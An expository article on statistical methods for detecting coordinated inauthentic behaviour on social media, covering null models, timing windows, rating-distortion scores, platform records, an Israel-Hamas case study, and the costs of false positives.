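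Text detectors can also work well when the test data resembles their training data. The detector that Cinus and colleagues used had a precision between 0.87 and 0.97 on about 2,000 test posts. In *TeleTwin*, a simple classifier separated simulated posts from real posts by the same channels with an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.66 when genuine posts from an earlier period replaced the simulated ones. But the classifier was trained on examples from the model whose posts it had to detect, and an investigator facing an unknown operator wouldn't have those examples.

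People are not a reliable substitute for automated detection. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots that had learned by trial and error to spread a message while avoiding suspension. The 86 active participants reported accounts they thought were bots, with an F1 score of 0.45 for men and 0.44 for women. Combining their reports with automated predictions worked better than using either alone.

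Correctly detecting that AI wrote the posts doesn't establish that the accounts are coordinated. Cinus and colleagues found that coordinated accounts posting about the 2024 US election used AI-generated text more than other accounts did on Telegram but less on Facebook, so treating AI text as a sign of coordination would have been misleading on Facebook.

Looking for concentrations of AI text may be more useful than judging single posts. In *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams*, Grimme (2026) ran a detector on individual messages, then combined the results by user, time and topic. This method recovered clear patterns from artificial campaigns he had added to real data. In real posts about the 2024 US election, it indicated growing amounts of AI-generated content and coordinated activity. The test on artificial campaigns is the stronger evidence because their membership was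 known. In the election data, a burst of AI-written posts on one topic could also have come from unrelated people using the same writing tools to respond to the same news.

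## What further evidence separates coordination from shared interest?

Further evidence helps distinguish coordination from shared interest only if one produces it more often than the other. Fifty football supporters may share the same ten articles, but they are unlikely to post within the same minute week after week, and much less likely to have registered their accounts on one laptop. Each kind of evidence can also have an innocent cause, and it is weaker when that cause is common.

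### Overlap beyond activity and popularity

Barber's null model gives the expected number of edges between an account and an item, but it doesn't show how surprising it is for two accounts to share as many items as they do. Silva, Pote and colleagues (2026), in *A null model to detect coordinated online behavior*, use the same idea to test each pair of accounts. They write the network as a list, with one row for every time an account used an item. They keep the column of accounts fixed and shuffle the column of items, so each account stays as active and each item as popular as before. Over many shuffles, account *i* uses item *j* an average of *k*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/*m* times, which is Barber's expected value. The shuffles also show how much the overlap between two accounts varies by chance.

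Silva and colleagues do this separately for hashtags, links and retweeted posts. They count how often each account used each item, then multiply the count by ln(1 + *N*/*n*), where *N* is the number of accounts and *n* is the number that used the item. With 1,000 accounts, an item that ten of them used gets a weight of 4.6, and one that 500 used gets a weight of 1.1. They calculate the cosine similarity between two accounts' weighted counts and compare it with 100,000 simulated pairs that are equally active. If *β* of the simulated pairs are at least as similar as the real pair, the *p*-value is

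*p* = (1 + *β*)/100,001

Two pairs of accounts in the Cuban dataset, both with a hashtag similarity of about 0.74, show why activity matters. For the less active pair, *p* was below 0.01, so chance would rarely produce such a close match. For the more active pair, *p* was above 0.9, so most simulated pairs were at least as similar.

When accounts choose at random from the list, the median similarity is about 0.2 for pairs with ten uses each and above 0.9 for pairs with 500. In a simplified case with 40 equally popular hashtags, two accounts that each make *k* random choices, with repeats allowed, have a similarity of roughly *k*/(*k* + 40), which is 0.2 for ten choices and 0.93 for 500. After ten choices, the accounts have mostly used different hashtags, but after 500 each has used every hashtag about a dozen times, so their counts are nearly the same. An investigator who flags every pair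 above a fixed similarity will therefore flag many accounts only because they use hashtags often.

Silva and colleagues used nine labelled operations to test eight ways of combining the *p*-values. The best method on average, with a mean AUC of about 0.75, multiplied each pair's *p*-values for hashtags, links and retweets, then multiplied the results for all of an account's partners. The table compares it with a version that used only each account's most suspicious partner.

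| Operation | Operation accounts tested | Controls tested | AUC, all partners | AUC, strongest partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venezuela, first dataset | 475 | 104 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Cuba | 428 | 1,505 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Ecuador | 227 | 358 | 0.93 | 0.86 |
| Emirates | 2,822 | 450 | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| Iran, third dataset | 173 | 113 | 0.76 | 0.58 |
| China, first dataset | 124 | 1,106 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
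| Iran, fourth dataset | 227 | 283 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Iran, first dataset | 313 | 416 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Iran, sixth dataset | 148 | 700 | 0.34 | 0.56 |

The results were nearly perfect for Venezuela and Cuba. On Iran's sixth dataset, six of the eight versions had an AUC below 0.5, so they typically ranked the operation's accounts as less suspicious than the controls. Reversing the best version's ranking would have given an AUC of 0.66, but an investigator without labels wouldn't know to reverse it.

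These figures leave out accounts with too little activity to test. In the first Chinese dataset, only 124 of the 699 operation accounts (18%) had enough. The scoring may also make accounts with long records, like the operation accounts in these datasets, look more suspicious. Such accounts tend to have more partners, and because every *p*-value is at most 1, each extra partner can make an account look more suspicious but never less.

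The null model contains no topics, as Silva and colleagues acknowledge. In the earlier example of a topic with 25 items, it would almost certainly give the two uncoordinated supporters the lowest possible *p*-value, about 0.00001.

### When the expected number of edges exceeds 1

Barber's expected value exceeds 1 for some busy accounts and popular items. In a network with 100,000 edges, for example, it is 500 × 400/100,000 = 2 for an account with 500 shares and an item with 400 sharers. The bipartite configuration model fixes this by giving each pair a probability of being connected, which is always below 1:

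*p*ᵢⱼ = *x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ/(1 + *x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ)

Each account has a positive number *x*ᵢ and each item a positive number *y*ⱼ. A computer finds the values that make every node's expected degree equal its observed degree.

This table compares the two null models for a network of four accounts and four items, in which one account and one item have degree 3 and the rest have degree 1.

| Pair | Barber's expected edges | Probability in the configuration model |
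|---|---|---|
| Busy account, popular item | 1.50 | 0.97 |
| Busy account, obscure item | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Quiet account, popular item | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Quiet account, obscure item | 0.17 | 0.11 |

Both models give the busy account three expected edges in total, but the configuration model spreads them more evenly. In a large, sparse network, *x*ᵢ*y*ⱼ is tiny for most pairs, so the two models give nearly the same expected values.

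*Inferring monopartite projections of bipartite networks* (Saracco, Straka and colleagues, 2016) uses the model to decide which links to keep in a projection. The chance that two accounts both share a particular item is the product of their separate probabilities of sharing it. Combining these chances across all items gives the probability that the accounts have any given number of items in common. The link between them stays if they have significantly more in common than expected. Bongiorno and colleagues find cores with a test that treats every item as equally likely to be shared, a weakness this method avoids.

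With 10,000 accounts there are about 50 million pairs to test, so accepting every *p*-value below 0.01 could produce 500,000 links by chance. Saracco and colleagues control the false discovery rate, the expected share of accepted links that are false. They sort the *p*-values from smallest to largest and find the last one that is no greater than its position in the list times *t*/*M*, where *t* is the chosen significance level and *M* is the number of tests. They accept the link with that *p*-value and all the links before it.

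Suppose five pairs have *p*-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.020, 0.045 and 0.600, and *t* is 0.05. The limits are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first three links stay. The stricter Bonferroni correction applies the 0.01 limit to every pair and keeps only two links. Saracco and colleagues recommend Bonferroni when even one false positive would be a problem, which is a good reason to use it before naming accounts publicly.

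One of their own tests, which linked countries to the products they export, shows that similarity can pass validation without coordination. A plain projection connected between 93% and 95% of all country pairs. In the validated projection for 2000, Australia, New Zealand, Chile and Argentina formed a separate cluster because of their seafood exports. These countries all have coasts and fisheries, and nothing in the test suggests that their governments agreed on what to export.

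### Bots in Italian and British politics

Caldarelli, De Nicola and colleagues (2019), in *The role of bot squads in the political propaganda on Twitter*, applied a directed version of the model to an Italian debate about migration across the Mediterranean. They collected about 1.08 million tweets from 127,275 accounts over a month in early 2019. They kept a link from an author to a retweeter only if the retweeter had shared significantly more of the author's tweets than activity and popularity could explain. Because the data was large and sparse, they used *k*ᵢ*d*ⱼ/*m* as an approximation, which made their null model close to Barber's.

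This left 14,883 accounts, of which a classifier had labelled about 2.5% as bots, compared with about 7% of the original accounts. So most of the bots' retweeting was compatible with chance. Among the remaining bots, the researchers found a group of 22 that amplified overlapping sets of 22 human accounts. Those human accounts included Matteo Salvini, then the interior minister, and nine of the ten most influential accounts in the network. The researchers described this as the first evidence of "bot squads" shared by several prominent accounts.

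The evidence doesn't show who ran the bots. A supporter who wrote software to retweet several right-wing politicians would produce the same pattern without the politicians knowing. The bot labels are also somewhat uncertain. The classifier was correct on just over 95% of its training data. If it mislabelled 5% of the genuine accounts here as bots, about 6,000 of the 9,396 bots it reported would be genuine accounts.

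In *Brexit and Bots*, Bruno, Lambiotte and Saracco (2021) used the model on more than 10 million tweets about Brexit from around the 2019 UK election. They connected likely bots to the hashtags they had retweeted, then looked for significant overlap. They found it for 12% of the bots in the community that supported Donald Trump, compared with 0.7% in the Labour community. The researchers treated a higher percentage as a sign of more coordination. But accounts that follow one campaign tend to use its hashtags even without coordinating, and the study gives no equivalent percentages for ordinary accounts.

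When Bruno and colleagues used links to websites as the items, they found no significant ties among the bots. They attribute this to the small variety of websites the bots shared. The same accounts looked organised when compared by hashtags, which an investigator who tested only links would have missed.

Labelled operations are a better test of the method. In *Maximum entropy networks for large scale social network node analysis*, De Clerck, Rocha and Van Utterbeeck (2022) projected account-hashtag networks for campaigns that Twitter had attributed to states. They compared the largest connected group of accounts before and after removing links that weren't significant. In the Honduran data, this cut the number of links from 4.2 million to 256,000 and raised the operation's share of the largest group from 20% to 78%.

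| Dataset | Operation's share of largest group before | Share after | Operation accounts still in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honduras | 20% | 78% | 84% |
| Serbia | 18% | 66% | 95% |
| Indonesia | 2% | 96% | 33% |
| Thailand | 32% | 97% | 31% |
| Cuba | 1% | 10% | 88% |
| China | 93% | 100% | 0.2% |

The operation's share rose in all six, but about 90% of the accounts in the Cuban group were still outside the operation, and the Indonesian and Thai groups lost about two-thirds of the operation's accounts. The test failed almost completely on the Chinese data, probably because 93% of the accounts in the largest group already belonged to the operation. The null model is fitted to the data, so when an operation dominates the data, its behavior is treated as normal. The researchers found no significant links in two of the smallest datasets, one Russian and one Iranian.

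The ordinary accounts in this study were ones that the operations had retweeted or replied to, and the data contained only some of these accounts' posts. They are therefore a less reliable comparison group than people who used the same hashtags.

Correcting for activity can also hide an amplifier. In a Qatari dataset, one operation account had interacted with more than 80% of the messages. The model filtered out that account's links to others as unremarkable, because an account that retweets almost everything will retweet any particular author often. Many of the operation's other accounts were connected only through this one, so they were cut off. Investigators should look at extremely active accounts separately before filtering.

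### Acting within minutes

The timing of posts can be evidence of coordination that isn't visible in a table of which accounts shared what. Magelinski, Ng and Carley (2022), in *A Synchronized Action Framework for Detection of Coordination on Social Media*, connect two accounts each time both use the same hashtag, link or mention within five minutes. Versions of this method ranked near the top in the comparison by Iannucci and colleagues.

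Magelinski and colleagues chose a short time window partly for ethical reasons. They worried that governments could use coordination detectors against protesters, especially those from minorities that already have little power. They argue that genuine organisers may ask people to post about a subject on a certain day, but seldom need everyone to post within minutes. A detector that looks only for very close timing should therefore avoid flagging most of them.

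Their own results weaken this argument. They studied 9.9 million tweets from 2020, which they had collected to examine protests against COVID-19 restrictions in the United States, and the method picked up three campaigns that had nothing to do with those protests:

- Local accounts of the Australian broadcaster 7News posted the same stories together. In one case, 11 accounts shared a report within about four and a half minutes.
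- Campaigners in Mexico, with support from Greenpeace, promoted a petition against single-use plastics that gathered more than 275,000 signatures.
- Tax inspectors in India asked the government to restore transfers between states so they could live with their families.

In both the Mexican and Indian campaigns, two accounts posted identical text in the same second. The detector correctly identified these campaigns as coordinated, but both were open about their aims. Close timing is therefore better at separating coordination from shared interest than at separating honest coordination from deception.

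Shared interest can also produce close timing. If two people each share an article at a random moment during the same day, the chance that they post within five minutes of each other is about 0.7%. If both get an alert from their football club's app and each posts at a random moment in the next half hour, the chance rises to about 31%, so they would match on about three of every ten articles without any plan. One of the timing null models in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination* allows for such joint reactions, but a fixed time window doesn't.

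A shared hashtag can also connect opponents. Magelinski and colleagues found strongly connected pairs of accounts that were posting opposing views, so they also looked for tweets that matched on two features, such as the same hashtag and the same URL, which made accidental matches less likely.

### How the window changes the result

The simplest way to check timing is to divide the day into fixed five-minute blocks and look for matches within each block, but this misses matches that straddle a boundary. Posts at 1:04 and 1:06, for example, are two minutes apart but fall into different blocks. Two posts *g* minutes apart have a *g*/5 chance of being split this way, so if gaps of up to five minutes are equally common, the method misses half of the matches. Magelinski and colleagues use a sliding window to avoid this.

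Panayiotou, Mannocci and Tesconi (2026), in *Setting the clock*, used 14 labelled operations to test how much these choices matter. They linked accounts that reposted the same message within windows of ten seconds to a day, then clustered the accounts with the Louvain method. Overlapping the windows made little difference to precision or recall. However, they merged each window with the next before clustering, which may already have recovered many of the matches that non-overlapping windows would miss.

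The length of the window mattered much more. With short windows, clusters made up mostly of operation accounts often contained very few other accounts. Longer windows brought in more ordinary users who had reposted the same messages. But some operations rarely showed up in short windows. For the joint Egyptian and Emirati operation, more than 80% of even the shortest windows contained a cluster made up mostly of its accounts. For the Armenian operation and one of the Venezuelan ones, almost none did. A ten-second rule would therefore catch the first operation but could miss the other two.

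The precision figures for short windows are higher than an investigator would get, because Panayiotou and colleagues calculated them only for windows with at least one cluster in which most accounts belonged to the operation. They needed the labels to identify those windows, and an investigator without labels would also have to check all the windows that had no such cluster.

Repeated matches did not reliably show which clusters belonged to an operation. In the Egyptian and Emirati data, the largest cluster in one-minute windows was almost entirely operation accounts for most of the campaign, yet pairs of accounts in it rarely reposted more than one message together within a window. Other clusters had many repeated matches but included ordinary users. An investigator who ranked clusters by the number of matches could start with the wrong ones.

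No single window suits every operation, so it is safer to try several and report how the clusters change. Malkamäki and colleagues add that any fixed cut-off turns a matter of degree into a yes-or-no answer.

### Distorted results and the accounts behind them

An investigator can also start with the effect of a campaign, and look for the accounts afterwards. Guo, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Principled Detection of Coordinated Manipulation from Aggregate Distortion and Account Reuse*, developed a method for this and tested it on product ratings. It has two stages:

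1. For each product and period, compare the new ratings with the product's usual ratings, without looking at who wrote them.
2. Fix those results, then add them up for each account that took part.

The comparison uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance ratings would have to move to turn one set into the other. If six of 30 ratings rise from four stars to five, the distance is 6/30, or 0.2. Even honest ratings differ a little from the usual pattern by chance, so Guo and colleagues subtract the average distance chance would produce. If a product's new ratings are 0.25 from the usual pattern, and honest samples of the same size would be 0.15 away on average, the evidence of distortion is 0.10. An account's score adds up the evidence from the products it rated, so an account with evidence of 0.10, 0.20 and −0.05 on three products scores 0.25.

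Subtracting the distance expected by chance keeps accounts from looking suspicious just because they are active. The method can also find accounts that rarely act together, as long as they keep appearing where results have shifted. It therefore adds evidence that shared content and timing don't provide.

To test it, Guo and colleagues altered real Amazon reviews. In selected blocks of 30 reviews, they raised six lower ratings to five stars, then assigned the changed reviews to invented accounts that each rated eight products. Every invented account had a twin with the same products and posting times in an unaltered copy of the data. Activity couldn't distinguish an invented account from its twin, but the accumulated evidence could, with an AUC of 0.744. In a separate test that mixed two kinds of manipulation, combining this evidence with repeated joint activity raised the AUC to 0.874, from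 0.750 for the better of the two measures alone.

The twins make this a careful test of whether distortion leaves a trace, but they also make the task easier than a real investigation. An honest customer who reviews a product during an attack receives the same evidence as the attackers, but the twins were in a copy without an attack. Guo and colleagues also ranked the invented accounts among about 1.68 million real ones in the same data. Using that ranking, an analyst would have had to inspect 5,144 accounts to find half of the invented ones, compared with 907 using a ranking by activity alone. The activity ranking did well partly because few real accounts had reviewed as many as eight of the selected products.

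Tastes and products also change without manipulation. In unaltered later reviews, the average evidence of distortion was 0.104, and planted attacks raised it by an average of 0.076. A product that a hobby forum recommends could therefore look manipulated, and enthusiasts who review many such products could accumulate high scores. On a social network, the same might happen to committed football supporters who take part every time their club trends.

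An operator can defeat the method by running the campaign without pause. In simulations where campaign accounts and ordinary accounts were equally active overall, the AUC was 1.00 when the campaign ran a fifth of the time and 0.51 when it ran constantly. An operator who uses each account only once also leaves no repeated activity to add up, and Guo and colleagues exclude such campaigns from the method's scope. For the fifty tax accounts, the method would work best if they pushed several articles up a list of trending stories, with quiet periods in between.

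### Devices, payments and registrations

A platform can see records that outside researchers usually can't, such as which devices an account uses, how it pays for advertising, and which phone number it registered with. Its investigators can put these records into the same kind of table as shared content, with a column for each device, payment card and phone number. A shared interest in football can explain why fifty accounts share the same articles, but not why they pay with the same card.

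Suppose, with invented numbers, that in 40% of operations and 0.1% of fan clubs, most accounts share a payment card. Finding such a card multiplies the odds that a group is an operation by 400. If 1% of groups are operations, the probability rises from 1% to about 80%. The tightest sharing pattern in the earlier invented example multiplied the odds by only 2.5.

Shared records can still have innocent explanations. A family may share a tablet, a library's computers serve hundreds of people, and a mobile network can give thousands of customers the same internet address. An agency may manage dozens of clients' accounts from one office and pay for all their advertising with one card. As with shared content, it helps to give popular items less weight. A phone number that fifty accounts registered with is much stronger evidence than an internet address that 10,000 accounts use. Even then, the records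 establish common control but not deception, since the 7News accounts probably share devices and an owner too.

A careful operator can use separate devices and cards, or pay real people to post from their own phones. A lack of shared records is therefore weaker evidence against coordination than shared records are for it.

Outside researchers mostly see a platform's decision but not the evidence behind it. Bruno and colleagues could tell that Twitter had suspended an account but not why, so they analysed suspended accounts separately from likely bots. Silva and colleagues say that platforms' lack of transparency makes data on past and current operations extremely difficult to obtain. Even limited technical data can help, as the app names did in Pote and colleagues' study.

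For AI-run accounts, the company that provides the model may have better evidence than the social network, because its records can include the operator's instructions. In 2026, for example, Anthropic discovered Russian and Iranian actors using Claude. An instruction to create fifty people who oppose a tax, and to have them share ten particular articles, would be direct evidence of a plan. However, a novelist or researchers such as Antonakaki and Ioannidis could also write such an instruction.

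## How would an investigation use bipartite modularity from start to finish?

Researchers outside a platform seldom see device records or an operator's instructions to a model, so they usually start with public posts. *Israel-Hamas War on X* is a well-documented example. It didn't use Barber's score, but it built the kind of table the score needs, so we can follow its steps and see where the score would fit.

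### From 4.6 million tweets to 11 groups

The tweets came from 1.5 million accounts, and nearly all were posted between 7 October and 15 December 2023. Each tweet contained at least one term connected with Palestine and one connected with Israel, and 88% were retweets.

The researchers built five account-content tables. For retweets, the content item was the retweeted account. For other posts, the items were hashtags, links and single words. They removed tracking codes from the links and reduced the words to their dictionary forms so that trivial differences wouldn't hide a match.

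The fifth table covered images, which people often crop, recolour or watermark before reposting. The researchers used the BLIP-2 model to turn each image into a list of numbers, then measured the distance between lists. To choose a cut-off distance, they compared 618 pairs of images by eye. With the cut-off they chose, 98% of the pairs the method counted as matches were the same image, so it would rarely link unrelated accounts. However, it found only 64% of exact duplicates.

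Next came two filters. The researchers dropped every item that fewer than five accounts had used, then every account with fewer than five of the remaining items. The resulting tables differed greatly in size:

| Content item | Accounts | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Retweeted account | 159,120 | 43,807 |
| Word | 49,339 | 19,025 |
| Image | 36,455 | 72,856 |
| Hashtag | 6,643 | 16,389 |
| Link | 227 | 500 |

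The researchers then projected each table onto accounts, giving rare items more weight, and kept only the most similar 0.001% of account pairs. They combined the remaining links into one network and found 11 groups of at least six connected accounts, with 542 accounts in total.

All the surviving connections between accounts came from retweets or words, but some accounts may still have coordinated by sharing links. The 227 accounts in the link table form only 25,651 pairs, so keeping one pair in 100,000 from that table would leave none, however similar the accounts were.

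The largest group mostly retweeted two accounts associated with Iran's Supreme Leader. Another retweeted the press office and publications of the Ahmadiyya Muslim community, and a third retweeted an Indonesian news aggregator. In each of three groups, accounts had pasted identical text, which was a ceasefire appeal linked to a Quaker lobbying organisation in one, a request for Starlink internet access in Gaza in another, and claims about an explosion at a Gaza hospital in the third.

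The choice of item can weaken a filter. Members of the ceasefire group had written almost nothing except the pasted appeal, but its words, about a dozen different ones, were enough to pass the five-item filter. If the item had been the whole text, the filter would have removed these accounts because each would have had only one item.

### What the researchers checked

The researchers read each group's posts and looked at whom it retweeted. They also examined the 191 posts that at least five accounts in the same group had retweeted. OpenAI's GPT 5.2 classified 12 of them as misleading, and one researcher checked those 12 against outside fact-checks. The researchers don't report checking the other 179 this way, so we don't know how many misleading posts the model missed.

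The 12 posts came from only three groups. Five came from a group of eight accounts that promoted a fact-checking organisation in fairly neutral language. An investigator who began with the group that used the most toxic language would have found none of the 12 posts there.

These checks concern what the groups said. They provide much less evidence about why the accounts were so similar, because the researchers didn't compare that similarity with randomised networks or clusters of control accounts. The researchers acknowledge that their signals can't definitively separate inauthentic coordination from legitimate collective action.

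### Where Barber's score would fit

An investigator could use Barber's score immediately after the filters, in place of the projection and the one-in-100,000 cut-off. *Building Digital Societies as Ecosystems* (2026) clustered a large two-sided network of programmers and the software projects they contributed to directly, using ordinary modularity, and found 163 clusters. It avoided projection partly because projection hides the difference between occasional contact and sustained work together.

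Because Barber's clusters include items, an analyst could see immediately which accounts a group was promoting and who else was promoting them. The method would not require choosing a similarity cut-off or comparing all of the roughly 1.2 billion pairs among the 49,333 accounts the study considered.

The investigation would mainly lose focus, because Barber's score assigns every account to a cluster, whereas the cut-off set aside about 99% of those accounts. Many of the clusters would probably be ordinary audiences, such as people who follow the same commentators. The resolution limit could also merge a group of eight accounts into one of these audiences.

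The word table would be a poor choice for Barber's score because almost everyone discussing the war uses the same common words. Copied passages would make better items, but the investigator would have to relax the five-item filter and treat a cluster built on one passage as weak evidence.

Running both methods makes sense because the projection is better at picking out a few extremely similar accounts, and Barber's score is better at showing the community around them. If a group appears under only one method, the investigator should find out why before going further.

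### A defensible sequence

The investigator should define the item before seeing any clusters, because afterwards it is easy to find a definition that makes a suspicious group look worse. If the item is the retweeted account, two people who retweet the same commentator share an item even if they never retweet the same post. Using individual posts as items is stricter, but it misses accounts that divide an operator's posts between them.

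An investigation would filter out accounts with too few items, then repeat the analysis with different minimums. If a cluster appears when the minimum is five items but disappears when it is four or six, it depends too much on an arbitrary choice.

The investigator runs the clustering many times and counts how often each pair of nodes shares a cluster, as in Morea's method. *Community detection in network neuroscience* (2020) describes a further step of clustering those counts and repeating the process until the runs agree on a consensus. In tests on other networks, *Consensus clustering in complex networks* (2012) found that the consensus was more stable than the best single run and closer to the true groups.

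A consensus partition assigns a cluster even to accounts that don't clearly belong in one. *Selecting representative community partitions under modularity degeneracy* (2026) describes an alternative that keeps only nodes that stay together when the network changes slightly. An investigator could remove a random 10% of the edges before each run and keep accounts that stay together in at least 95 of 100 runs.

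**Comparison with random networks** removes clusters that activity and popularity can explain, but passing this test isn't enough to show coordination. Dense groups of control accounts can pass such a test too, as they did in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*.

**The investigator compares the group with control accounts.** This means running the same search on people with the same interest, over the same dates and with equally long records. USC Viterbi's *Investigating State-Backed Information Operations* (2025) reports that the controls in Pantè and colleagues' study came from the same regions as the operations. For the Ahmadiyya group, suitable controls would be members of other religious communities who follow their own press offices. If those people form equally tight clusters, the Ahmadiyya cluster needs no further explanation.

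After finding a co-sharing cluster, an investigator would look for independent evidence of coordination. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026) divides evidence into technical traces such as domain registrations, behaviour such as cross-posting, and context such as the political aims of the messages. A co-sharing cluster is evidence of behaviour, so a technical trace would add more than another kind of shared content. The second test also has to suit the case. In *Israel-Hamas War on X*, no pair of accounts matched on more than one kind of content, so requiring two kinds would have discarded all 11 groups.

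**People should review the accounts.** Minici and colleagues did this with their 34 suspicious pro-Trump accounts. Besides the matching profiles, they found that four of the websites the accounts promoted were copies of one another. The profiles are stronger confirmation than the websites because the researchers had selected the accounts using links, not profiles. Reviewers should also see some control accounts without knowing which they are, because someone who expects to find an operation may mistake ordinary enthusiasm for evidence of one.

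A review should assess coordination, source, authenticity and impact separately, as *Revisit the Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour detection tree* (Romero Vicente, 2024) does in its separate branches. The Quaker appeal probably passes the coordination test easily, but its source was not hidden. The review would still need to establish whether the accounts that pasted it belonged to real supporters, and the researchers thought a network of retweet bots was possible.

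### Matching the decision to the evidence

Each step can justify a stronger decision than the last, provided the cluster has passed the earlier ones.

| What the investigator has | What it can support |
|---|---|
| A stable cluster | A lead: an analyst reads the accounts |
| More overlap than in random networks and among control accounts | A research claim that the group shares more than its interests would predict |
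| Independent evidence of a common plan, confirmed by reviewers | A public label describing the coordination |
| Evidence that each account broke a specific rule, such as using a false identity | Suspension of those accounts |

The last row concerns individual accounts because a cluster may contain bystanders. To make the research claim, a researcher can describe a group's size and behaviour without publishing its members' usernames.

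The decision should also determine how strict the rule is. *Social Cybersecurity Chapter 13* (2020) advises choosing a threshold for high precision when false positives would do serious harm, and for high recall when missed cases would. An investigator can therefore use a loose rule to find leads and a strict one to choose accounts for suspension.

### How often a flag would be right

Suppose an investigation produces 1,000 clusters, of which 10 are coordinated, and applies a rule that flags 90% of the coordinated clusters and 5% of the others. The rule flags 9 coordinated clusters and about 50 of the 990 others, so only about 15% of the flagged clusters are coordinated.

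Suppose the investigator then applies a second test with the same error rates to the flagged clusters. If the two tests make mistakes independently, about 8 of the 9 coordinated clusters and only 2 or 3 of the 50 innocent ones stay flagged, so about 77% of the remaining flags are right. But the two tests together miss about 2 of the 10 coordinated clusters, compared with 1 for the first test alone.

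The result in this example depends mostly on the two tests being independent. Football supporters who share the same articles may also post at the same time, because they get the same alerts. If half of the innocent clusters that fail the first test also fail the second, about 25 are still flagged, and only about 25% of the flags are right. Silva and colleagues note that the kinds of evidence they combine aren't independent, so they don't treat their combined scores as true *p*-values.

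The results also depend on how common coordination is:

| Coordinated clusters per 1,000 | Flags that are right after one test | After two independent tests | After two tests, if half of the false alarms recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 24% | 3% |
| 10 | 15% | 77% | 25% |
| 100 | 67% | 97% | 78% |

Investigators usually don't know which row applies. *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies* (2022) describes how this uncertainty led to circular reasoning in research on bots. Researchers chose a low threshold if they expected many bots and a high one if they expected few, so their results matched their expectations. An investigator who estimates the number of coordinated clusters by counting flags would make the same mistake. Reporting the result for several plausible rates is better.

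The 5% error rate is uncertain too. An investigator can estimate it by applying the rule to clusters of control accounts, but if the rule flags 5 of 100 such clusters, the true rate could plausibly be from about 2% to 11%. If 10 of 1,000 clusters are coordinated, the share of flags that are correct after the first test could then range from about 31% (at a 2% error rate) to 8% (at 11%). An average also hides differences between communities, which were large in the *TeleTwin* experiment.

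### What a report should disclose

Readers need enough detail to judge whether another reasonable analyst would have found the same group. A report should therefore give:

- the definition of a content item, the filters and every cut-off, including those the investigator tried and abandoned
- the number of runs, and how often the named accounts stayed together
- the null model, how the investigator chose the control accounts, and how many of their clusters the rule flagged
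- the number of clusters the investigator examined and dismissed
- the independent evidence, and which important records the investigator couldn't obtain.

Investigators can easily leave out the number of clusters they dismissed, but one striking group is much weaker evidence if they looked through 1,000 clusters to find it.

Smith and colleagues recommend stating confidence ranges and gaps in the evidence, partly because they expect more attributions to face challenges in court. They also distinguish several levels of attribution. An investigator may be able to show that an operation ran from a particular country but not that its government ordered it. Investigators should report only the level of attribution that the evidence supports.

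A single probability can give a false sense of precision. EU DisinfoLab (2025) turns 50 indicators into a score from 0 to 100% for the probability of coordinated inauthentic behaviour. The checklist helps reviewers apply the same standards to each case. But a score of 70% can't be read as a 70% chance unless someone has checked how often campaigns with that score turned out to be inauthentic, and that frequency also depends on the base rate.

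### Who bears the cost of errors

In the example with 10 coordinated clusters, suppose each cluster contains 50 accounts. Acting on the first test alone would wrongly affect nearly 2,500 accounts, and acting after two independent tests would still wrongly affect about 125.

These mistakes are likely to affect people whose ordinary habits resemble a campaign. Activists paste the same appeal because an organiser asked them to. Fan groups do something similar, and Cinelli and colleagues cite online fandoms as an example of harmless coordination between people. Members of a diaspora may share the same few outlets because few others publish in their language. Competing news aggregators repeat the same agency reports.

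For some of these groups, a correction may come too late. The people asking for Starlink access were responding to a real communications blackout in Gaza, so a suspension that the platform reversed a month later would still have silenced them during the blackout. People can also keep believing a false public accusation after it is corrected, especially if it links a diaspora group to a foreign government.

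An investigator also has to distinguish the accounts in a cluster from the accounts they promote. The Indonesian aggregator had more than 120,000 followers by 2026, and only 6% of its retweets came from the group that led researchers to it. That group spread a post falsely reporting that a hostage was alive, which was a reason to act on the post, but removing the aggregator because of who retweeted it would have mostly affected readers outside the group.

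Too much caution also harms people, because they continue to see the campaigns that investigators miss. Minici and colleagues deliberately used a strict threshold. Lee (2024) reports in *Researchers uncover an information operation threatening the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* that, as a result, the 34 accounts were probably only a small sample of the coordinated activity.

But suspending more accounts doesn't necessarily do more good. *Israel-Hamas War on X* simulated two ways of choosing accounts to remove. Removing the nine accounts that had most often retweeted the known misleading posts cut the group members' retweets of those posts by 19%, and five of the 12 posts lost all their retweets from the groups. Removing as many as 30 of the accounts that had most often retweeted any of the 191 popular posts didn't fully suppress any misleading post. Most of the accounts removed by this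 second method were heavy promoters of advocacy.
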